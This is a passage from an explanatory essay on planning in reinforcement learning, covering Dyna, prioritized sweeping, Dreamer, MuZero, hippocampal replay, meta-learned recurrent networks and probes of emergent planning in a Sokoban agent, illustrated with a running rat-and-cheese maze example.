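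The two kinds of learner also share some components. Both have to recognize which state they are in, turn sights and tastes into amounts of reward, and decide when to explore. An animal that has stopped pressing a lever because the food ran out may start again almost immediately when the food returns. A single cached value would take time to rise, but an animal that recognized the earlier situation could reuse the value it had learned there. Some of what looks like fast model-free learning in people may be working memory, as when someone remembers that the last choice won.

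They still see value in the framework, which helped to explain dopamine and has definitions precise enough to test. They think it may be enough for work on artificial intelligence or education, where researchers need to know what information a learner uses but not which brain circuits use it.

Others keep the distinction between habits and goals but change how the two fit together. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* defends them as separate systems that interact, with habits triggered directly by a context. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, the two work together. The animal evaluates and selects whole sequences of actions, while stored links between situations and responses control the individual movements. Neither view requires habits to be cached values. Researchers also still use the terms "model-free" and "model-based". In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested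 whether people can learn which strategy suits their environment, and concluded that the environment's demands guide the choice.

The progression from trial and error to foresight is best understood as a ranking of algorithms by the changes they can adjust to before acting again. A learner with only cached values for its actions cannot adjust to a new reward or a new route. A successor representation can adjust to new rewards on familiar paths, and a planner with an accurate world model can adjust to both kinds of change. Habits built by repetition alone rank below trial and error because they do not respond to reward at all. The salt rats have no clear place in this ranking because they foresaw an event but not the result of an action.

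A single score cannot show which strategy an animal or a person is using. In the two-step task, people could get an intermediate weight because they mix planning with cached values, or because they plan with a mistaken idea of how the task works. To tell these apart, researchers need to find out what people believe about the task as well as what they choose.

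## Does planning in the background count as foresight?

How well a planner adjusts to a change also depends on when it plans. A decision-time planner predicts the consequences of its options when it faces them. A background planner does this between choices and uses the results to update its stored values or policy. It then acts on those, and may not predict anything at that point.

### Learning from imagined steps

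Sutton's Dyna is the classic background planner. In a simple version called Dyna-Q, the agent applies Q-learning to both real and imagined experience:

1. The agent takes an action, usually the one with the highest cached value and occasionally a random one.
2. It uses the reward and the next state to update the cached value of that action.
3. It records in its model which reward and which state followed the action.
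4. It picks a state it has visited and an action it has taken there, looks up the recorded result, and updates the cached value as if this had just happened. It does this n times and then returns to step 1.

Without steps 3 and 4, this is ordinary Q-learning. Even with them, the agent only looks up its values when it has to move. Sutton's 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* calls this behavior fully reactive because "no planning intervenes between perception and action."

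A simulated maze of 47 squares shows how much imagined steps help. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Its first run takes about 1,700 steps, however much it imagines. An agent with no imagined steps needs about 25 runs to find a nearly ideal route, while one with 5 imagined steps per real step needs about five runs and one with 50 needs three.

Without a model, the value of the goal moves back only one step per run, as it would have for a Q-learner in Tolman's maze. With 50 imagined steps for each real step, it moves almost all the way back to the start during the second run, while the agent is still wandering near the entrance. A model-free learner that spreads credit over several recent actions would also need fewer than 25 runs.

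Tolman's late-rewarded rats may have learned by planning in the background. They ran the maze once a day, so a rat that first found food on day 11 had until day 12 to propagate the food's value back through all fourteen choices. It could then have run the maze well using only cached values.

### Choosing what to imagine

Picking imagined steps at random wastes most of them. After the first run in the 47-square maze, nearly every imagined step leads from a state worth 0 to another state worth 0, so it doesn't change any value estimates.

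Prioritized sweeping concentrates on updates that will change the agent's values. The agent keeps a list of actions whose cached values differ from those its model implies, with the largest difference first. It updates the first action on the list, then checks every action that leads to the state where it made the change. Any action whose value is now off by more than a small threshold joins the list. The effects of a surprise anywhere in the maze therefore spread backward along the routes that lead to it.

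One comparison used a grid with 3,277 states:

| | Q-learning | Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps needed | 531,000 | 62,000 | 28,000 |
| Value updates needed | 531,000 | 3.1 million | 1.0 million |

Dyna needed about a ninth of the real experience that Q-learning did, but almost six times as many updates. Prioritized sweeping needed less than half as much experience as Dyna and a third as many updates. Whether it is worth doing more computation to save experience depends on which is scarcer. In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper on prioritized sweeping, temporal-difference learning took 100,000 observations to become as accurate as a classical model-based method was after 3,000. But it needed so little computation for each observation that it could process 250,000 in five minutes. When experience is freely available, an agent may do better to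 collect more of it than to do more computation on what it already has.

In the cheese maze, the trained rat has a cached value of 4 for the left turn and 3 for the right. Suppose it learns elsewhere that cheese is now worthless, and its model records this. With a learning rate of 0.5, it needs two backward sweeps:

- In the first sweep, the rat imagines taking the cheese and getting nothing, so the value of the cheese turn falls from 4 to 2. It then imagines turning left, toward a junction now worth 2, and the value of left falls from 4 to 3.
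- In the second sweep, the value of the cheese turn falls from 2 to 1, and the value of left falls from 3 to 2.

On its next run the rat goes right, without having visited the cheese again. It needed four imagined steps, but would have needed 15 on average if it had picked at random among the maze's six turns.

This works only if the model has an entry for cheese. The simplest Dyna model stores each reward under the action that produced it, so bad cheese in another cage would not change the entry for the turn that leads to cheese. The rat also needs time before it chooses. If it learns at the entrance that the cheese is bad and has to choose immediately, it goes left.

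Practice in an inaccurate model can also entrench a mistake. In another simulation, a shorter path to the goal opened after 3,000 steps. The standard Dyna agent never found it, because its model still had a barrier there and planning kept reinforcing the old route. A variant called Dyna-Q+ solves this by adding a bonus to the imagined reward for actions the agent hasn't tried lately, which grows with the square root of the time since the last try. A path that closes causes less trouble, because the agent runs into the obstacle and corrects its model.

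### Practice inside a learned world

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, applies the same idea to tasks in which the agent sees only images. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes it as an instance of Dyna. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) explains how Dreamer trains. A neural network compresses each image into a code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The agent then imagines 15 steps ahead from moments in its stored experience. These imagined steps train a critic, which stores values, and an actor, which stores the policy.

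Dyna-Q updates its values from both real and imagined experience. Dreamer trains its actor and critic only on imagined experience and uses real experience to train the world model. When Dreamer acts, it uses part of the world model to summarize what it has seen so far, but not to compare possible futures. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, therefore call Dreamer's policy reactive and its training a form of offline planning.

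The second version, DreamerV2, was the first model-based agent to reach human-level performance on 55 Atari games, according to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025). The latest main version, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practiced inside its own model of the game.

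Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Still, no earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. The imagined practice contributed, because a version with the same world model that only imitated the players was less successful and slower.

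However, Dreamer 4 did not foresee the whole route to a diamond. Its world model stays consistent for only about 9.6 seconds, and the agent relies on learned values for anything beyond the end of an imagined sequence. During the test, the researchers also gave the agent a fixed series of subtasks leading to the diamond. Within those limits, the model was accurate. People playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model the researchers tested.

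### When each kind of planning does better

In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) compared the two kinds of planning in theory and in small grid worlds. They began with classical algorithms that store everything in tables. Their decision-time planner made one round of improvements to a fixed policy, while their background planner, a version of Dyna, kept improving its policy until it was the best one according to its model.

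They proved that when both planners use the same model, the background planner does at least as well if the model ranks the two resulting policies correctly, and the decision-time planner does at least as well if it ranks them the wrong way round. A more thorough planner gains more from a good model and loses more from a bad one. With enough exploration, a tabular model becomes accurate, so the background planner eventually does at least as well. But this result depends more on how thoroughly each agent planned than on when it planned.

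The result changed when Alver and Precup used neural networks. Their decision-time planner searched ahead, relied on cached values beyond that, and learned those values only from real experience. The background planner could also learn from imagined experience, which was often wrong because the network generating it was imperfect. These errors slowed its learning, and agents that learned only from imagined experience sometimes never performed well.

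The background planner also adapted more slowly when the task changed. It kept learning from simulations of the old task until its model reflected the change. When the agents faced new layouts without further training, the decision-time planner did better because it could still improve on its stored policy.

Dreamer 4 shows that learning from imagined experience alone can work on a much harder task, though it had a far more powerful model and its game didn't change. A bad model can harm both kinds of planning. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most planners that generate their own targets will pursue unreachable ones. Training a separate component to reject such targets improved several kinds of planner.

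Combining the two kinds of planning often helps. In Spieler and Behnke's method, the stored policy proposes a few short sequences of actions, the world model predicts their results, and the agent adjusts the actions to increase the predicted reward. The agent then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. The method uses 15 model predictions per decision, while a common planner that samples hundreds of sequences uses 9,216. Adding the method to Dreamer raised its average score on each of the four tasks they tried, for example from 182 to 298 on a hopping task.

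Those agents also learned faster, so better training may account for some of the gain. Spieler and Behnke made a cleaner comparison with another type of agent, whose stored policy had learned to imitate a planner. They tested the same trained agents with and without planning at the moment of choice:

| Task | Stored policy only | With decision-time planning |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-link pendulum | 564 | 596 |
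| Running as a humanoid | 458 | 531 |
| Reaching as a humanoid | 2,117 | 4,348 |
| Pressing a button (success rate) | 100% | 67% |

Planning roughly doubled the score on the reaching task, so the stored policy had not captured the model's full benefit. With only three training runs per task, the differences on the pendulum and button tasks could be due to chance.

Background planning can also happen closer to the moment of choice. Burchi and colleagues let Dreamer-type agents keep training while being tested in unfamiliar mazes, where they had to remember the locations of colored targets. Each agent updated its world model and policy as it explored, using both new and old experience. In the largest two-dimensional maze, continued training raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185, close to a human player's 201. In the smallest maze, where it was already doing well, its score barely changed.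 A background planner adapts poorly to a new place if its training ends before it gets there, but background planning doesn't require training to end then.

### Replay in brains

Rats may do something similar to Dyna. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, which each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses or sleeps, these cells often fire in sequence, tracing a route through the maze in a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay, and it can run forward or backward.

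Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw (2018), in *Prioritized Memory Access Explains Planning and Hippocampal Replay*, proposed that the brain replays whichever memory would improve future choices the most:

Priority = gain × need

Gain is how much more reward the animal can expect in a state if the replay changes what it does there. Need is how often it can expect to be in that state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the rat in the cheese maze could replay the left turn and the worthless cheese as one sequence, and that this lowered the value of left to 0. It would then choose right, worth 3, instead of left, so the gain would be 3. If the cheese had instead become twice as good, the value of left would rise to 8, but the gain would be 0 because the rat would go left anyway. Prioritized sweeping would give both changes high priority because it ranks changes only by their size.

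Their theory explains why replay often runs backward from a reward just after the rat has found it, when there is most to gain from updating the steps that led there. Before a run, need matters more, and replay tends to run forward because need is highest for the places just ahead. But an animal could not calculate the exact gain without first working out the result of the replay. The theory therefore describes which memories would be most useful to replay, but not how the brain finds them.

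In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto looked for signs of background planning in people's choices. Participants first learned a task with two stages. They then learned that the rewards in the second stage had changed, without repeating the first stage. When they returned to the first stage, many changed their choices to suit the new rewards. Participants adjusted less well if another task had kept their minds busy, but a short rest helped.

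Mental load could interfere with either kind of planning. The effect of rest is better evidence for background planning, because someone who works out the answer at the moment of choice shouldn't need a break beforehand. Gershman and colleagues concluded that a model-free system controls behavior and a model-based system trains it by replaying and simulating experience. This is plausible, but we can't tell from choices alone whether people replayed anything. Rest might also have strengthened their memory of the new rewards, which would help even if they planned only at the moment of choice.

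### Foresight before a choice and during it

There is a good case for calling Dyna's planning foresight. Turning left failed in the rat's model, so the rat didn't have to make that mistake in the maze, which is the purpose of Dennett's inner environment. Dyna also meets Godfrey-Smith's stricter requirement that a Popperian creature have an internal way to work out what would happen if it did a particular thing. If the model had recorded that the cheese was still good, the rat would have gone left, so its choice depended on the predicted outcome.

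On the other hand, when the rat stands at the entrance, it only compares a 2 with a 3. Another rat could have arrived at the same two numbers by visiting the worthless cheese three times. Both rats would now make the same comparison and go right, and they would differ only in how they got their values. If they learned at that moment that the carrots had spoiled too, both would still go right.

People also act on earlier foresight. Someone who hears a forecast of rain at breakfast may put an umbrella by the door and pick it up an hour later while thinking about something else. It would be odd to deny that this person foresaw the rain. But the person can usually remember why they took the umbrella, and can leave it behind if the forecast changes. Dyna's model also contains the reason for turning right, but the agent doesn't consult the model when it acts.

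| | Q-learning | Background planning | Decision-time planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent works out consequences | Never | Between choices | At each choice |
| How news that the cheese is worthless changes its choice | After two or three visits | After enough imagined steps | In the next calculation |
| Basis of the choice when it acts | Values from past reward | Values partly from imagined reward | Predicted outcomes |

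Background planning therefore involves foresight when the agent forms a preference, but the agent later acts on that preference without looking ahead. It can avoid a mistake it has never made, as long as its model covers the danger and it has had time to practice in that model. It responds to anything it learns after that practice no more flexibly than a model-free agent would.

The boundary between background and decision-time planning is blurry. Zhao defines background planning as planning that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision. If the rat stopped at the entrance and replayed the left turn until its value fell, it would be using Dyna's method to plan at decision time. In Mattar and Daw's theory, replay during rest and planning before a choice are likewise the same operation. An experimenter could test which kind of planning an animal relies on by varying the time between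 the news and the choice and keeping the animal busy in between. A decision-time planner should still change its choice, whereas a background planner should often fail to.

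## What does MuZero foresee when it searches?

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, searches ahead in a learned model before each move. It later uses the search results to train its stored policy and values, so its planning informs both the current move and later ones. It reached a superhuman level at chess and Go this way, although it was not trained to predict what the board would look like.

### From given rules to a learned model

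MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, did not need to learn a model because its programmers gave it the rules. It started from random play and learned from games against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network took a position and produced a probability for each move and a value from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then used both to decide which continuations to examine. In a 100-game match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. It searched far more selectively, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

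AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead. MuZero still receives a list of the legal moves in the actual position, but beyond that position its search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

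It uses three neural networks:

- The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari video game, into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value for it.

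A rat built like this would turn what it sees at the start of the cheese maze into a hidden state. From that state and the action "left", its dynamics network would predict a reward of 0 and a second hidden state. Its prediction network would give the second state a value near 4. From the second state and the turn toward the cheese, the dynamics network would predict a reward near 4.

### One search, step by step

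MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. Traditional versions estimate the value of a new state by playing random moves from it, whereas MuZero uses its prediction network's estimate.

Each simulation starts at the present state and follows the action with the highest score at every point:

Score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

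Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. P(a) is the probability of a under the stored policy. N(a) counts the earlier simulations that took a from this point, and N counts those that took any action from it. c starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly. The score therefore favors actions that have turned out well, and also those that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

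Suppose the rat's policy gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. Of the first nine simulations, seven went left and averaged 3.4, and two went right and averaged 2.8. If values in the tree run from 0 to 4, the rescaled averages are 0.85 and 0.70:

- Left: 0.85 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 3 / 8 = 1.13
- Right: 0.70 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 3 / 3 = 1.20

The tenth simulation goes right, even though left looks better so far.

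When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not tried from that point, it expands the tree. The dynamics network predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction network predicts a policy and a value for that state. To back up the result, the program adds the rewards along the path to the value at the end, discounting later amounts, and includes the total in the average for each action on the path. If the tenth simulation comes to 3, the average for right rises to (2 × 2.8 + 3) / 3 = 2.87, but its score falls to 1.11 because the search has now tried it three times. Left scores 1.15, so the eleventh simulation goes left.

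Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. MuZero then chooses by how often the search took each action from the present state:

Probability(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T)

The sum covers every available action b. If 40 simulations went left and 10 went right, the rat goes left 80% of the time when T is 1 and 99.6% of the time when T is 0.25. In Atari, T fell from 1 to 0.25 during training, so MuZero explored less as it improved.

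### Training on the results of search

To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of past play and encodes its starting point as a hidden state. It then runs the dynamics network forward for five steps, using the actions that MuZero really took. At each step it compares the predictions with these targets and adjusts all three networks together to reduce the errors:

| Prediction | Target |
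|---|---|
| Reward | The reward MuZero actually received |
| Value | In board games, the final result; in Atari, the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows |
| Policy | The share of simulations in which the search took each action |

In the example, the policy put left at 60% and the search put it at 80%, so training moves the policy toward 80%. The next search then starts from a better policy and can improve on it again. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also does a form of background planning, repeating the search on old games with its latest networks to get better targets from the same experience.

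Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in 2019 that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best model-free agent, and it beat that agent in 42 of the games. Until then, the strongest board-game programs had used planning, while the strongest Atari programs had been model-free.

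Researchers have since adapted MuZero to other kinds of task. Sampled MuZero searches over a small random sample of actions when there are too many to consider, as in controlling a robot's joints. Gumbel MuZero changes how the search divides its simulations so that even a few can improve the policy. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on both. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports scores well above those of DreamerV3 in several domains with limited experience. *UniZero* (2024) uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, as the world model, which helps when a task depends on much earlier events. ScaleZero, the agent in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), handled 48 Atari, control and text-game tasks about as well as agents trained on one task each, or better. COMET, described in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree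 Search* (2026), divides the hidden state into separate slots for objects.

### What the hidden states contain

MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, not future observations, so its hidden states can leave out anything that makes no difference to those predictions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) formally defines this idea. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same results in the Bellman equation. If an experimenter replaced the cheese in the maze with ham that the rat liked just as much, a value-equivalent model would not have to change. Such a model can be simpler than one that predicts every detail of an image, which helps an agent with limited capacity.

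In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turned hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to line up five stones, the decoded boards were accurate for a few imagined moves and then blurred. The pictures were worse in Atari games, where small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout could disappear. These pictures probably overstate how much an ordinary MuZero retains, because training with the extra network pushed the hidden states to keep visual detail.

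The Gomoku search tree also contained move sequences that could not occur in a real game. In one, White completed a line of five after Black had already won. The predicted value still favored Black, and values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, averaging over many simulations canceled out some of the errors, which helps explain how MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model. However, in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when the search used thousands of simulations.

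MuZero's model only needs to predict values accurately, but it might not do so. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Breakout and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The test compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. The error was close to zero for short stretches of MuZero's own behavior, but it grew with the number of steps and was larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the two simpler tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because a search can't identify a good policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

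He and colleagues then let MuZero search without guidance from its stored policy, so that it treated all actions as equally promising at first. They also replaced the stored values at the ends of branches with random play inside the model. This unguided search worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. It did much better on the pole task when a perfect model replaced the learned one. The stored policy therefore saves time and also steers the search toward actions that MuZero often takes, where its model is most accurate. Similarly, a rat that nearly always went left would have a good model of the left side of the maze, but its predictions about the right side would be unreliable.

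The learned model worked much better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it performed about as well as AlphaZero's search, which used the real rules. The stored policy guided MuZero's search, so the result doesn't show that the model would be accurate for moves MuZero seldom considers.

### When the search helps

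MuZero searches during both training and play, so its scores alone can't show where the search matters. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from one stage at a time. They tested the agents on eight tasks, including Atari games, control of simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

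| Where the agent used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, where it gave the policy better targets and led the agent to more useful experience. Searching in the final test added little on most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen something similar in Atari, where a trained MuZero played well even when it chose moves from its stored policy alone. On most of these tasks, then, the stored policy had already learned nearly everything the search could find, so MuZero would usually have chosen about as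 well without looking ahead.

Deep search was often unnecessary even in training. Looking only two steps ahead produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go. More search at test time could also lower performance. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that errors in the model were adding up.

Errors in the stored values were a separate problem. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to a search that tried every action in turn, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. The values were probably unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took. This explanation fits He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's search depends on its policy to keep it to situations familiar from training.

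Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps in unfamiliar places by giving agents new mazes in a small version of Ms. Pacman. Planning with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to about 125 simulations, but with more simulations scores dropped sharply. Planning with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than they would have after training on the new mazes.

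### Looking ahead to worthless cheese

MuZero's design suggests that it would still seek cheese that had become worthless. Suppose a rat with MuZero's three networks has learned to go left for cheese, and then eats cheese in another cage and becomes ill. Back at the start of the maze, it searches by imagining a left turn and then a turn toward the cheese. Its dynamics network predicts a reward of about 4, as it did before the illness, so the rat goes left. More simulations would not help, because they would rely on the same prediction.

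Unlike the simple planner described earlier, MuZero does not store the value of cheese separately, where the bad news could change it. It learns to predict reward from a hidden state and an action, and the hidden state need not record that the reward was cheese. The rat would therefore keep going left until further training changed that prediction.

There are ways around this. The networks might happen to represent cheese similarly in the cage and the maze, so that learning about it in the cage also changed the prediction in the maze, but MuZero's training doesn't require this. A rat that could observe its own hunger, and had trained both hungry and full, could learn to predict a different reward in each condition. But it would need to have already learned what cheese is worth to a full rat.

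An experiment by van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, supports part of the inference. They trained MuZero to drive a simulated car to either of two goals, worth 4 and 2. They then reduced the better goal's reward to 1 and let MuZero practice only near that goal. An ideal planner would then head for the other goal from anywhere on the track. MuZero needed more training before it did so reliably. They measured this by counting training steps in proportion to how often the agent still failed. MuZero's best result was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for a version of Sarsa and 0 for an ideal planner.

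In this case MuZero had received the new reward, so it had a chance to correct its prediction near the goal. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, think its stored values were part of the problem, because training updates them only for states that the agent visits. Both the rewards MuZero predicts during a search and the values it uses where the search stops can therefore be out of date.

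Looking ahead and representing outcomes apart from their worth are therefore different abilities, and a learner can have either one without the other:

| | Represents outcomes apart from their worth | Doesn't have to |
|---|---|---|
| Searches ahead when it chooses | Planner with a separate reward model | MuZero |
| Doesn't search | Successor representation | Q-learning |

A learner with a successor representation can avoid the worthless cheese without searching. MuZero can still go to the cheese after searching, because it predicts the reward and not the food itself. An animal that fails the devaluation test might also have looked ahead only to a reward.

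### Planners with a separate reward function

Some planners have both abilities because they predict observations and receive the reward function separately. One example is PETS, a family of methods included in van Seijen and colleagues' survey. A PETS agent learns to predict the next state, and its designers supply a function that gives the reward for each state. If they changed the function so that cheese was worth 0, the agent would use the new value in its next search without retraining.

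*World Action Planner* (2026) compares a robot that plans in a learned model with one that imitates expert demonstrations, and proves that planning has the advantage when there are enough different tasks. The proof assumes that the planner can calculate the reward for any task when it plans. If the planner had to learn each task's reward from samples, the proof would no longer establish this advantage.

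These planners give up some of what made MuZero successful. Van Seijen and colleagues note that predicting observations directly is feasible only when the observations are fairly simple, and someone has to write the reward function. An agent can instead learn to predict reward, but it then risks the same problem as MuZero. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, learns its model from images and searches ahead to choose actions, but it also learns its reward predictions. Wan and colleagues found that it also adapted poorly when the reward at one goal changed.

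## Can an agent trained without a model learn to plan?

MuZero and PETS search ahead because their designers gave them a search procedure. Many other agents have no such procedure and learn by a model-free method such as actor-critic. A network trained this way could still learn to plan, because the training method does not determine how the network chooses actions.

### A learner inside a network

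In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a recurrent network, which has a memory because it carries activity over from one step to the next. At each step the network received its latest observation, action and reward. A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's weights over many rounds of a task whose payoffs kept changing. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new rounds.

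With its weights frozen, the network could no longer learn from the original algorithm, but it kept learning through changes in its activity. When it had to choose between two options, it tried both and gradually settled on the better one. It also adjusted to new results with a learning rate orders of magnitude higher than the original algorithm's.

In the two-step task, the frozen network behaved like a planner. After a win that followed a rare transition, it tended to switch its first choice. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one.

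However, Akam and colleagues showed that a sophisticated habit can produce the same choices. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, acknowledges this. The 2018 paper traced the influence of the last five trials, which excludes a rule based only on the latest result but not a learner that tracks which planet is currently better.

Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, found that networks of this kind probably learn to track which planet is better. They compared the networks' choices with those of several algorithms. A planner and a learner that tracks the better planet both fit well overall, but only the second matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial, and the match improved with more training. Model-free training therefore produced a new and faster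 learner, but probably not one that predicts where each ship will go.

### Solving Sokoban without a built-in search

The puzzle Sokoban is a harder test. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with an actor-critic method. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. It performs the same computation at every square, so its internal activity keeps the layout of the board. It has no built-in search procedure and is not trained to predict the next position. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating the future.

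Guez and colleagues proposed judging whether an agent plans by how it behaves. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute. Their network did all three. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

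They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Researchers should look inside such a network before deciding, because a large enough collection of habits could produce the same moves on familiar kinds of level, as MuZero's stored policy often does without its search. Behavior alone might not show whether the network was planning or following habits until something unusual happened.

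### Reading the network's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to guide its actions. An agent can meet this definition without a separate world model.

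They used linear probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from weighted sums of a network's internal activity. For every square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and received only the activity for that square, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. Probes given the board instead of the network's activity did much worse.

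When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the routes developed, arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. If each step offers three options, searching ten steps in one direction means checking 59,049 sequences, while searching five steps from each end means checking 486.

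The network also revised its routes. In one level it first marked a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers, the decoded plans predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy. This helps explain why extra time was useful in Guez and colleagues' experiment.

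To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table gives the range across the network's three layers.

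| How often the network took the long way | With the probe's patterns | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the boxes | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Pushing a box to its target | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The decoded plans also changed, which suggests that the network formed a new plan and then followed it. Plans and the benefit of waiting emerged together early in training, when saved versions of the network with more accurate decoded plans gained more from extra time.

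This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaced a bad one.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled much of that gap by working out what the weights do in another network of the same design. Its activity is arranged in 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number usually means that the agent or a box will later move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

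The weights that connect neighboring squares extend the routes. For example, in a channel for moving right, they pass activity from each square to the one on its right. They therefore encode where a push to the right will take a box, which is part of a world model. Obstacles add negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it, so another route can take its place. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

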